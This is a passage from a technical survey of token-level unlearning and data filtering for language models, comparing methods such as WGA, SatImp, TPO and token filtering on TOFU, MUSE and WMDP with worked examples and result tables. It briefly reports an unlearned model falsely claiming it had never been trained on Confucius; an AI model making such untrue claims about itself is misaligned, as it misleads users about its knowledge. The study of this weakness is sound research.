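Token rewards lowered the forget score by 2.6 points under PPO and 6.9 under GRPO, with little change in what the model retained. But under PPO, they made the model more likely to leak facts when given adversarial prompts. The entropy term reversed this, though the model retained somewhat less knowledge. The complete method did no better than NPO on adversarial prompts, so its advantage is limited to direct questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts.

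The improvement over *RULE* was larger on Qwen2.5-7B, where the forget score with GRPO fell from 43.5 to 29.0, though the retain score also fell, from 49.6 to 46.8. On MUSE, KARU with GRPO kept more of the retained knowledge than *RULE* (60.0 against 55.6) and forgot slightly more. With PPO, it also retained more (30.3 against 13.6) but reproduced more of the forget text verbatim (7.8 against 2.2).

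The forget scores don't show whether the knowledge is gone, because a refusal shares few words with the correct answer and scores close to zero either way. When asked about Confucius, the KARU model generated a claim that it had not been trained on information about him. This claim is false and can reveal the deletion.

The recognizer also limits which knowledge the method can target, a weakness Xu and colleagues acknowledge. It suits facts about people and places. The TOFU answer about advice to leadership authors contains no names, so a recognizer would find nothing in it to penalise, and the added targets would have to come from the reference answer.

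## Turning token scores into a training loss

After scoring every token, a developer still has to decide how to use the scores in the loss. The scores can stay continuous or be converted to weights of 0 and 1. The tokens not selected for forgetting may need their own loss, and the forget loss on the selected tokens needs some way to stop. In published tests, these choices have often mattered as much as the quality of the scores.

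### Hard selection or soft weighting

Yang and colleagues tested three hard selections on TOFU, each of which gives the selected tokens in an answer a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. Top selection picks the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so it is a hard version of SimImp. Bottom selection picks the most probable tokens, like SimSat, and random selection picks tokens at random.

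The table gives extraction strength for Llama-2-7B with a retain loss, on the retain set and then on the forget set. The original model scored about 0.85 on both.

| Tokens in the forget loss | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (gradient difference) | 0.482 / 0.094 | 0.206 / 0.000 | 0.210 / 0.000 |
| Least probable 10% | 0.556 / 0.173 | 0.493 / 0.120 | 0.322 / 0.000 |
| Least probable 20% | 0.469 / 0.089 | 0.441 / 0.000 | 0.241 / 0.000 |
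| Most probable 50% | 0.841 / 0.871 | 0.719 / 0.713 | 0.630 / 0.639 |
| Random 10% | 0.754 / 0.319 | 0.457 / 0.155 | 0.384 / 0.011 |
| All, with WGA weights | 0.760 / 0.055 | 0.665 / 0.000 | 0.647 / 0.003 |

The row for random selection assumes that the published table lists the share of tokens left out. This appears to be the case because the table's results at 0.1 resemble those of gradient difference, and its results at 0.9 show much less forgetting.

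Selecting the most probable half of the tokens in each answer had little effect on the forget set in the 1% task. In the Velling sentence, the four most probable tokens are the full stop, "Velling", "Mara" and "born". They include neither of the sentence's two facts, and together they receive 0.07 of the total push of 0.47. The retain loss can easily undo a push that small.

Top selection has the opposite problem. Once "Tallinn" becomes improbable, it stays among the least probable tokens, so the program keeps selecting it and gradient ascent keeps lowering its probability.

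Yang and colleagues conclude that soft weighting works better than hard selection. But WGA also reduces a token's weight as the model forgets it, which a fixed weight of 1 can't do, so the comparison tests saturation as well as softness. With TokenUnlearn, Wu and Zhou found that hard selection mostly beat soft weighting. But their soft weights barely distinguished the tokens, which explains the result just as well as an advantage of hard selection would. Neither experiment shows whether weights of 0 and 1 are inherently better or worse than intermediate weights.

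### Selection changes the step size

Unlearning only a random tenth of the tokens retained far more than gradient difference did on all three tasks, partly because leaving out the other nine tenths makes the forget loss much smaller.

The size of this effect depends on how the program averages the loss. For an answer of $T$ tokens with weights $z_t$ of 0 or 1, there are two natural choices:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t\log p_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{\sum_t z_t}\sum_t z_t\log p_t$$

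The first divides by the length of the answer and the second by the number of selected tokens. In the Velling sentence, when "Tallinn" and "1961" are the selected tokens, the divisors are 9 and 2. The table shows the resulting push on the logits.

| Push on | All nine tokens, divided by 9 | Two targets, divided by 9 | Two targets, divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tallinn" | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.050 |
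| "1961" | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.075 |
| Seven ordinary tokens | 0.024 | 0 | 0 |
| Total at the start | 0.052 | 0.028 | 0.125 |
| Total when all nine probabilities are near zero | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

Dividing by 9 leaves the push on each target unchanged, but the total falls to about half at the start and to less than a quarter later. Dividing by 2 makes the push on each target 4.5 times as strong.

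Zhou and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so scaling the whole objective hardly changes the steps. If the objective includes a retain loss, though, scaling down only the forget loss still shifts the balance toward retention.

That shift can be mistaken for a benefit of selection. When Yang and colleagues halved every token's weight on the 5% task, the model trained with gradient difference retained as much as it did with their hand labels. A fair test of a selection rule compares it with a run without selection whose forget loss has been tuned to a similar strength.

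Methods follow different conventions. ETW rescales its weights to sum to the number of tokens, while SatImp's hard selections use weights of zero or one. A program that divides by the number of selected tokens also has to skip answers with no selected tokens.

### Smoothness and granularity

Soft weights can be nearly equal or very uneven. In SimSat and SimImp, the exponent controls this, and an exponent near 0 gives every token a weight near 1. Yang and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 5. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B with a retain loss, again with the retain score first:

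| Weights | Exponent | Forget 1% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSat | 0.1 | 0.503 / 0.055 | 0.506 / 0.000 |
| SimSat | 1 | 0.760 / 0.055 | 0.647 / 0.003 |
| SimSat | 5 | 0.823 / 0.097 | 0.625 / 0.025 |
| SimImp | 0.1 | 0.425 / 0.111 | 0.206 / 0.000 |
| SimImp | 1 | 0.511 / 0.222 | 0.226 / 0.000 |
| SimImp | 5 | 0.729 / 0.558 | 0.286 / 0.000 |

Models trained with uneven weights generally retained more and forgot less. For SimSat, exponents from 1 to 5 kept most of the knowledge meant to be retained while removing nearly all of the forget set.

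SimImp with an exponent of 5 retained a lot on the 1% task mainly because it unlearned little. It gives "1961" a weight of $0.15^5$, or less than 0.0001. The 1% task also ends after roughly 13 updates, because Yang and colleagues made five passes over its 40 answers, with 16 answers per update. The 10% task has 125 updates, enough for some probabilities to fall, which raises SimImp's weights toward 1 and speeds up the forgetting.

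A developer also has to decide how many tokens share a weight. Yang and colleagues compared a separate weight for each token with three coarser versions. One ranks the tokens in an answer by weight, divides them into groups and averages the weights within each group. Another gives each answer a single weight, and the coarsest averages the answer weights over the whole batch. The table uses SimSat with an exponent of 0.7.

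| Tokens that share a weight | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.658 / 0.119 | 0.442 / 0.135 | 0.631 / 0.172 |
| Answer | 0.712 / 0.149 | 0.553 / 0.148 | 0.728 / 0.183 |
| Group | 0.579 / 0.069 | 0.529 / 0.000 | 0.605 / 0.001 |
| None (one weight per token) | 0.724 / 0.041 | 0.636 / 0.000 | 0.660 / 0.001 |

Separate weights did best overall, although one weight per answer retained more on the 10% task. The shared weight also left much more of the forget set intact, and the Velling sentence shows a possible reason. If the weight is the answer's probability raised to the exponent, and the model forgets "Tallinn" first, so that the word's probability falls to 0.01, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.61 to 0.007. The shared weight then drops to 0.03, and unlearning nearly stops for "1961" too, even though the model still knows the year. A separate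 weight for "1961" would stay at 0.89.

Using one weight per answer is an advantage if there is no retain loss. In that setting, it retained 0.18 on the 5% task, while separate weights retained nothing, though neither result is usable.

### Training on the tokens left out

A weight of 0 removes a token from the forget loss but doesn't keep the model's prediction of it stable. In Zhou and colleagues' test on the 5% TOFU task, ten passes of NPO on whole answers (about 60 updates) cut Llama-2-7B's utility score from 0.76 to 0.11. When they restricted NPO to the words that ChatGPT had marked as unwanted, utility still fell to 0.21. They report this as a 74% decline, though the rounded scores in their table give 72%.

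To find out why, they tracked the loss on the unmarked words at each update. It rose, although nothing in the objective was pushing it up, because an update for "Tallinn" also changes parameters the model uses to predict "was".

Their first remedy is a preservation loss, which is ordinary training on the unmarked words of the forget set:

$$\ell_{\text{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_F\big[\log p_\theta(\bar y\mid x)\big]$$

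Here $x$ is the question and $\bar y$ is the set of general words in its answer. For the Velling sentence, the loss covers the seven ordinary tokens. A retain loss also raises the probability of "was", but in sentences about other people. The preservation loss raises it right after "Mara Velling", where the forget loss has disturbed it most. The preservation loss also doesn't need a retain set.

The preservation loss makes a labelling mistake more harmful. If the identifier misses "Tallinn", a weight of 0 only excludes the token from the loss, but the preservation loss trains the model to recite it.

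When Zhou and colleagues added this loss to the restricted NPO, the loss on general words stayed low and forget quality was similar. Utility still declined, though much more slowly, and the model's predictions remained far from the original model's on both the forget and retain sets, so they also changed the forget loss.

### Lowering a logit instead of a probability

Their explanation for the remaining damage is that a model can make "Tallinn" less probable in two ways. It can lower the logit of "Tallinn" or raise the logits of other tokens. A loss on the probability does both. For the target $y$ and any other token $k$,

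$$\frac{\partial\log p_y}{\partial z_k} = -p_k$$

Gradient ascent therefore raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, and these increases add up to the decrease in the target's logit. Suppose the probability of "Tallinn" has fallen to 0.05 and the remaining 0.95 is spread evenly over 20 other cities. The logit of each of those cities then gets an upward push of almost 0.05. Zhou and colleagues argue that such side effects distort the model's predictions and harm its general knowledge.

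Their logit preference loss acts only on the logits of the unwanted words:

$$\ell_{\text{LPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\beta\,d\right)\right], \qquad d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i^{\text{ref}}-z_i^{\theta}\right)$$

The answer has $n$ unwanted tokens, $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ and $z_i^{\theta}$ are the logits of token $i$ in the original and the current model, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The number $d$ is the average drop in these logits so far. Differentiating gives the downward push on each one:

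$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{LPL}}}{\partial z_i^{\theta}} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta d}}$$

The push starts at $1/n$ and shrinks as the logits fall. If all other logits stay fixed, the logit of "Tallinn" must fall by 6.8 for its probability to go from 0.90 to 0.01, and the logit of "1961" must fall by 5.6 for its probability to go from 0.85 to 0.02. After drops of this size, the push is still about a quarter of its initial strength with $\beta = 0.32$, the value that worked best for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task.

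Unlike gradient ascent, this loss works on a perfectly memorized secret from the first update. If "Tallinn" has a probability of 0.999, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.001 under gradient ascent and $1/n$ under the logit loss, which is 0.5 in the Velling sentence.

The loss isolates the target less well than the formula suggests. The logit of "Tallinn" is the dot product of the token's vector and the hidden state, so training can lower it by changing the hidden state, which affects every other logit at that position. In principle, a model could also reduce this loss by lowering every logit at that position by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities unchanged and let it still recite the city.

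Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO) is the sum of the two losses. The table shows results on the 5% TOFU task. Forget quality is TOFU's p-value, so anything above 0.05 passes. "Marked words" means the forget loss covers only the words ChatGPT marked.

| Method | Llama-2-7B: forget quality ↑ | Utility ↑ | Llama-3.2-3B: forget quality ↑ | Utility ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
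| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, marked words | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| NPO, marked words | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| TPO | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| NPO, marked words + retain loss | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| TPO + retain loss | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

On Llama-2-7B, TPO without a retain loss did better on both scores than NPO with marked words and a retain loss. The ordinary words of the forget set can therefore partly replace a retain set if a developer has none. But on the much longer texts of MUSE, TPO without a retain loss left the model with none of the knowledge it should have kept.

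Marking words didn't always help by itself. On the 3B model, it raised the forget quality of NPO with a retain loss but cut utility from 0.60 to 0.44. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the utility of KTO with a retain loss from 0.73 to 0.08. KTO is a preference method that also uses "I don't know" as a safe answer.

The tuning in this comparison favours TPO. Zhou and colleagues searched for TPO's best $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.5 but left NPO at its default of 0.1, where NPO's brake on unlearning is weak. A larger $\beta$ might have preserved more utility for NPO too. The large gap on Llama-2-7B is probably real, but part of it may come from the difference in tuning.

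### A forget loss with a minimum

Unlike plain gradient ascent, the saturated loss in ATWU has a minimum. To find it, let $f(p) = p^{\beta}\log p$. The product rule gives

$$f'(p) = \beta p^{\beta-1}\log p + p^{\beta-1} = p^{\beta-1}\,(1+\beta\log p)$$

This is zero when $\log p = -1/\beta$, so

$$p^{*} = e^{-1/\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(p^{*}) = -\frac{1}{e\beta}$$

The derivative is negative below $p^{*}$ and positive above it, so $p^{*}$ is a minimum. The loss is lowest at a probability of 0.37 when $\beta = 1$, and at $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, when $\beta = 0.2$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes the model forget more deeply, whereas a larger exponent in SimSat or WGA weakens the push to forget.

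The formula lets a developer choose how far the model forgets by setting $\beta$. A model that never saw the Velling sentence gives "Tallinn" a probability of 0.01, "1961" 0.02 and the second "in" 0.60. Matching these probabilities would take $\beta$ values of 0.22, 0.26 and 1.96. No single value fits all three tokens, but the values for the two facts, "Tallinn" and "1961", are almost the same.

All this assumes that the program differentiates the factor $p^{\beta}$ along with the logarithm. WGA as described earlier treats it as a constant, which gives a different gradient. The downward push on the token's logit is

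$$\underbrace{p^{\beta}(1-p)}_{\text{weight held fixed}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{p^{\beta}(1+\beta\log p)(1-p)}_{\text{weight inside the loss}}$$

| Probability | Gradient ascent | $\beta=1$, fixed | $\beta=1$, inside | $\beta=0.2$, fixed | $\beta=0.2$, inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
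| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

With the weight held fixed, training always pushes the token's probability down, and the push fades only as the probability nears zero. With the weight differentiated as part of the loss, the push disappears at $p^{*}$ and reverses below it, so training pulls an over-forgotten token's probability back up. In most software, the two versions differ by a single instruction that treats the weight as a constant.

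That instruction matters a great deal when $\beta$ is large. ATWU used $\beta = 7$ on TOFU. If the gradient also passed through the weight, the loss for a token with a score of 1 would be lowest at a probability of 0.87, so a fact with a probability of 0.85 would become slightly more likely. With a score of 0.5 in the exponent, the minimum would be at 0.75. A model with such probabilities would still recite most facts, yet Yüce and colleagues report a judged forget quality of 95.2. They describe the weight as part of the loss and mention holding only the token scores fixed, but their code may hold the whole weight fixed.

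A developer can also keep a loss without a minimum and stop training early. In the runs with bottom selection, Yang and colleagues saw three stages, which they call unlearning, stabilization and collapse, with sharp changes in the gradient between them. The model loses the forget set during unlearning, recovers some retained knowledge during stabilization, and loses that knowledge again during collapse. They recommend stopping during stabilization. The stages were this clear only with bottom selection, so it is uncertain how well the gradient changes indicate when to stop with other losses.

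### Oracle labels need a good loss

Yüce and colleagues tested the labels and the loss separately on the 10% TOFU task with Llama-3.2-1B. They used the ChatGPT labels from TIF as oracle labels. The table also includes results for ATWU's learned scores.

| Token weights | Forget loss | Judged forget quality ↑ | Retain degradation ↓ | UQ ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
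| No selection | Saturated (WGA) | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Oracle labels | Saturated | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| ATWU scores | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| ATWU scores | Saturated | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| ATWU scores | Saturated, score also in exponent | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

Oracle labels with gradient ascent scored slightly lower than a saturated loss with no token selection. Combining the two more than doubled either score. They address different problems, since the labels remove the direct push on "was" and saturation stops "Tallinn" from taking an ever larger share of the updates.

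With plain gradient ascent, better labels made little difference. The n-gram version of SU scored 39.7 and ETW scored 39.4, almost the same as the oracle labels. With a loss this poor, counting word sequences worked about as well as having ChatGPT read each question and answer.

With the oracle labels, gradient ascent also produced much less forgetting than saturation, which seems odd for an unbounded loss. This is probably because Yüce and colleagues tuned each method's settings to balance forgetting against retention, and gradient ascent may keep that balance only if its updates are small.

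Each result comes from a single run, so the two-point gap between the first two rows is too small to rank them. Adding saturation to the oracle labels raised the score by nearly 47 points, much more than the variation between versions of the code. MMLU accuracy, which measures general ability, stayed between 44.9% and 45.3% in all of these runs, compared with 45.1% for the original model, so the damage was mostly to knowledge close to the forget set.

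### Masking the loss and masking the input

Giving a token a weight of 0 removes its term from the loss, but the token remains in the input, where the model can use it to predict other tokens. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) shows how this can undermine unlearning.

Masked diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, using the words on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. An earlier method, Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU), trains such a model to imitate an anchor, a frozen copy of the original that doesn't see the question. At each training step, MDU blanks out a random part of the answer and compares the two models' predictions only at the blanks.

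Part of the problem is that MDU minimises the divergence $\text{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{anchor}})$, whose gradient almost vanishes when the model is nearly certain. Garber and Tirer reverse the order to $\text{KL}(p_{\text{anchor}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$. Suppose the model gives "Tallinn" a probability of 0.999, the anchor gives it 0.01, and both divide the rest among other tokens in the same proportions. The gradient with respect to its logit is then 0.011 in MDU's order and 0.989 in the reversed order.

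The other problem is that the anchor's input includes part of the answer. If a quarter of the TOFU answer "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa" is blanked out, the anchor may be given everything except "full" and "is". MDU applies no loss to the visible name, but the name still affects the anchor's predictions at the blanks. If only part of the name is visible, that part can help the anchor complete the rest.

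The earlier example of hiding Mara Velling's name shows the same effect. When the name was still visible in the answer, "1961" kept a probability of 0.80. An anchor with that prediction would train the model to keep producing the year.

Garber and Tirer therefore blank out the whole answer in the anchor's input, while the model in training still sees a partly visible answer. With both changes, they report that their method forgets at least as completely as MDU on TOFU and RWKU, with better retention. The unlearned model often gives an empty answer to forget questions. They consider this safer than a fluent answer, which may contain the secret or a convincing falsehood.

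Left-to-right models have the same problem. Gradient ascent on "1961" lowers its probability after "Mara Velling was born in Tallinn in". If a user asks only for the year, the city doesn't come before the answer, and the unlearning may carry over only partly. A developer could replace "Tallinn" with a random city in the input and keep the forget loss on "1961".

The same replacement would be harmful with a preservation loss. In the answer "Mara Velling was born in Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, in 1961", the phrase "the capital of Estonia" is general geography as long as "Tallinn" is visible. If the city is hidden in the input, training on that phrase teaches the model to link Velling to the capital of Estonia, which reveals her birthplace.

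## Long documents and whole fields of knowledge

Most of the evidence on token selection comes from TOFU, where an answer is a sentence or two long and usually adds a name, a date or a place. An annotator can compare the answer with the question to see which part is new. A single sample from the Harry Potter half of MUSE is more than ten times as long as the largest TOFU forget set, and it has no accompanying question.

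Long documents also repeat facts. Suppose ten articles in a news archive mention Mara Velling's birthplace and the identifier misses the mention in one of them. The preservation loss then reinforces the city in that article while the forget loss suppresses it in the other nine. In a novel or a technical corpus, it can be unclear which words the model should unlearn.

### When the wording is the target

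A novel might contain the line "She closed the door and listened to the rain." None of these words is private or rare. The rights holder wants the model to stop reproducing the novel's words in order over many sentences, so no single token contains the protected content.

A token mask can still select the places where the text could easily have continued differently. Almost any model predicts "door" after "She closed the". After "listened to the", a model that was not trained on the novel spreads its probability over many words, while a model that has memorized the page puts nearly all of it on "rain", so suppressing "rain" interrupts the recitation.

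Stopping a model from copying a long text exactly takes few target tokens, as it does with a memorized phone number. One effective target in every 50 tokens is about 4,000 targets in a 200,000-token sample, or 2%.

One wrong word is enough to hide a birthplace, but it barely changes a copied passage. A model that wrongly writes "listened to the wind" and then continues with the novel's next sentence has copied 49 tokens out of 50, and its ROUGE score is still 0.98. A user can also type the correct word and let the model continue. The mask therefore has to be dense enough that the model's text departs from the original and doesn't return to it.

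On MUSE, Zhou and colleagues used only their DistilBERT identifier. It suits the purpose fairly well because it picks out unexpected wording, but it also marks most invented names. The fan encyclopedia in the Harry Potter retain set is full of the same names, so the mask probably suppresses names the model should keep.

When the forget document is a novel, the preservation loss causes a different problem. If the mask marked a third of the words, this loss would train the model on the other two thirds, in their original order and context. On MUSE, Zhou and colleagues tried only weights from 0 to 0.01 for this loss. They don't explain the range, but a larger weight might have restored the text they wanted to remove.

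### Results on news articles and novels

Besides verbatim copying and answers to questions, MUSE measures privacy leakage. An attacker can try to tell from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. The AUC measures how well such an attack separates the forget texts from similar texts that the model never saw, and the leakage score compares it with the AUC for a model retrained without the forget set:

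$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Papers report the score as a percentage, and zero is ideal. A large negative score means that the model still predicts the forget texts better than texts it was not trained on, and a large positive score means that it predicts them worse.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B on the news articles. Every unlearning method in it includes a retain loss. TPO, the loss from the TIF framework, lowers the logits of marked words.

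| News | Verbatim ↓ | Forget knowledge ↓ | Leakage → 0 | Retain knowledge ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 | −99.8 | 54.6 |
| Retrained model | 19.8 | 31.7 | 0.0 | 55.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.9 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 5.9 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 45.0 | 109.6 | 42.4 |
| SimNPO | 35.3 | 53.0 | −97.2 | 45.8 |
| TPO | 29.4 | 54.7 | −6.1 | 43.7 |

TPO cut verbatim copying by about half but removed little of the knowledge. Its knowledge score fell by 9 points on the articles it should forget and by 11 on the articles it should keep. NPO without a mask copied nothing, forgot more and retained almost as much. The case for TPO on the news articles therefore depends on its leakage score, which was much closer to the retrained model's. Gradient ascent and NPO both have a leakage score of 109.6, which is probably the maximum, reached when every forget article looks less familiar than every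 unseen one.

The results on the Harry Potter books are for ICLM-7B, a model of the same size:

| Books | Verbatim ↓ | Forget knowledge ↓ | Leakage → 0 | Retain knowledge ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7 | 45.9 | −57.1 | 69.4 |
| Retrained model | 13.9 | 30.1 | 0.0 | 69.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.2 | 3.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −27.9 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 1.6 | −25.8 | 52.7 |
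| TPO | 0.3 | 3.0 | −21.8 | 40.2 |

All four methods, including TPO, nearly eliminated copying here. SimNPO, which doesn't select words, scored 12.5 points higher than TPO on retention, so the paper's claim that their utility is comparable is generous. TPO's leakage score is the closest to zero, but only by 2.4 points. All four methods also left models that knew far less about the books than the retrained model, which could still answer some questions about them.

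The tables can't show what the mask contributed, because the baselines ran on whole documents with different losses, and there is no TPO run without the mask or NPO run with it. Wan and colleagues isolated the effect of selection in their earlier comparison on the same news articles and found only a small gain.

Confidence weights gave a different balance between forgetting and retention in the MUSE tests by Yang and colleagues. With a retain loss, SatImp and WGA removed all the measured forget knowledge from both the news and book halves. Their scores for retained knowledge were about 36 on news and 37 to 38 on books. SatImp's leakage score on news was 50.5, a sign of over-forgetting, although the researchers chose among ten saved versions of each model partly by that score. Without a retain loss, both methods scored zero for retained knowledge on both halves.

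### When the target is a whole field

Choosing tokens is harder still in technical text. In the harmless sentence "Insulin lowers blood sugar by moving glucose into cells", a named-entity tagger or a list of technical terms would mark "insulin" and "glucose". But the knowledge also depends on the ordinary words "lowers", since "raises" would make the sentence false, and "into", which gives the direction of the movement. "Insulin" and "glucose" also belong to general biology, which the developer may want the model to keep.

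Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not work for such targets, because in benchmarks like WMDP the knowledge often lies in the distribution of words rather than in specific tokens. They did not run TIF on WMDP.

Yang and colleagues tested SatImp on WMDP, using Zephyr-7B-beta and 125 training steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, and it should be low for biology and cybersecurity and high for MMLU. Random guessing gives about 25%.

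| Method | No retain loss: biology | Cyber | MMLU | With retain loss: biology | Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.6 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 64.6 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.7 | 27.4 | 26.6 | 42.7 |
| NPO | 52.6 | 46.2 | 56.1 | 26.5 | 30.7 | 44.3 |
| SimNPO | 35.2 | 35.6 | 34.2 | 26.2 | 31.6 | 44.5 |
| WGA | 24.7 | 26.2 | 29.6 | 25.9 | 29.9 | 48.1 |
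| RMU | 24.8 | 29.6 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 55.2 |
| SatImp | 24.7 | 24.6 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 28.2 | 53.9 |

Without a retain loss, SatImp reduced accuracy on biology and cybersecurity to chance, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.5% to 32.0%. The model lost about four fifths of its MMLU accuracy above chance. Token weighting alone therefore did not separate hazardous knowledge from the rest. A weight based only on probability is the same for a word in a dangerous procedure and an equally predictable word in a school textbook.

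With a retain loss, SatImp scored 53.9% on MMLU, 22 points higher than without one, and its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions still fell close to chance. Weighting tokens also helped, since gradient ascent with the same retain loss scored only 42.7% on MMLU. RMU, which doesn't weight tokens, scored slightly higher than SatImp on MMLU but forgot much less. The methods used their TOFU settings, so tuning them for WMDP could change the ranking.

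The MMLU scores with a retain loss may also be too high, because the paper's appendix describes the retain set as coming from MMLU. If that set includes test questions, the model could have memorized some answers. The paper doesn't say whether it does.

### Filtering tokens before the model learns them

Researchers can compare filtering tokens with filtering whole documents more cleanly during pretraining, when they control all the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and tried to keep them from learning medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models of this size are too weak to show dangerous abilities. Of the subjects they wanted the models to learn, biology was the closest to medicine.

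They first had to define medicine. They included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but excluded psychiatry, public health and non-medical genetics.

They then labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a language model's hidden states. It represents each hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of thousands, and many of these features respond to one recognizable topic. Theirs had about 16,000 features and was trained on the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, an openly available language model. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. The researchers dropped features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600 medical features.

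The labelling rule has two steps:

1. Mark a token as medical if at least two medical features respond to it very strongly, at four or more standard deviations above their average.
2. Mark a token next to a marked one if any medical feature responds to it at all, and repeat until nothing changes.

The second step extends the label from a keyword to a span, so it aims to mark all of "insert the catheter", not only "catheter". The researchers chose the thresholds mostly by inspecting the results, and they describe the labels as noisy.

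Running a nine-billion-parameter model on an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labels on 8.2 million tokens to train a classifier that needs less. It combines the hidden states of two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and feeds them to a linear classifier. Context from both sides matters for a word like "virus", which may belong to medicine or to computer security. On unseen web pages, the final version had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a much larger general-purpose model. F1 combines the share of marked tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that the classifier finds.

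### What happens to a filtered token

The researchers tried two ways of filtering. Loss masking leaves the medical token in the input but removes its term from the training loss. If $z_t$ is 1 for a medical token and 0 otherwise, the model minimises

$$-\sum_t (1-z_t)\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

In unlearning, a weight of 1 means that training lowers the token's probability, but here the same label only stops training from raising it. The second way, removal, also replaces the medical token in the input with a special placeholder, so the model can't use the original token to predict later words.

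For comparison, a document classifier removed whole documents. Its F1 of 0.941 was higher than the token classifier's on its own task, so poor classification doesn't explain the results. Only about half the tokens in the documents it labeled medical were medical. Just 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so removing a few whole documents leaves many medical passages in the others.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each version of the data. When loss on medical text was equal, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology papers than those trained with document filtering. The paper plots this gap but doesn't state its size.

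Both kinds of filtering brought the 1.8-billion-parameter models' accuracy on two medical exams close to guessing. Token filtering slightly reduced accuracy on biology but had no effect on the other subjects. The difference was clearer in free answers. When asked how adults get botulism, the model with document filtering still connected it with contaminated food, while the model with token loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

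Token removal also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. After a short round of refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused these questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing general requests notably more often. The model trained with document filtering refused general requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that a model can easily learn to tell tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not.

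### Scale and noisy labels

Filtering worked better in larger models. Rathi and Radford measured how much computation an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation to match a model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering.

The larger figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, seems to rely on extrapolation. In compute-optimal training, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so the 1.8-billion-parameter model used about 900 times as much as the 61-million-parameter model. A 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to an unfiltered model smaller than any in that range. Token filtering still had the larger effect at every size tested.

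The classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers flipped labels at random, even a small increase in this error rate made filtering much less effective. Flipping 10% of the labels, for example, would raise the error rate to about 19%.

A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, which removes more medical tokens but also more harmless ones. Large models can still learn enough from the harmless text that remains, though the aggressive filtering also lowered performance across the board. Coarse labels were less of a problem than random errors. When a classifier learned from a language model's labels for whole sentences or documents, the resulting token filter was only slightly worse.

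### What carries over to a trained model

A classifier of this kind could also mark which tokens to unlearn in a technical forget set that has no questions, and it can learn from sentence labels if nobody can label single tokens. If the forget set resembles the medical documents in this study, unlearning whole documents would suppress about as many harmless tokens as medical ones.

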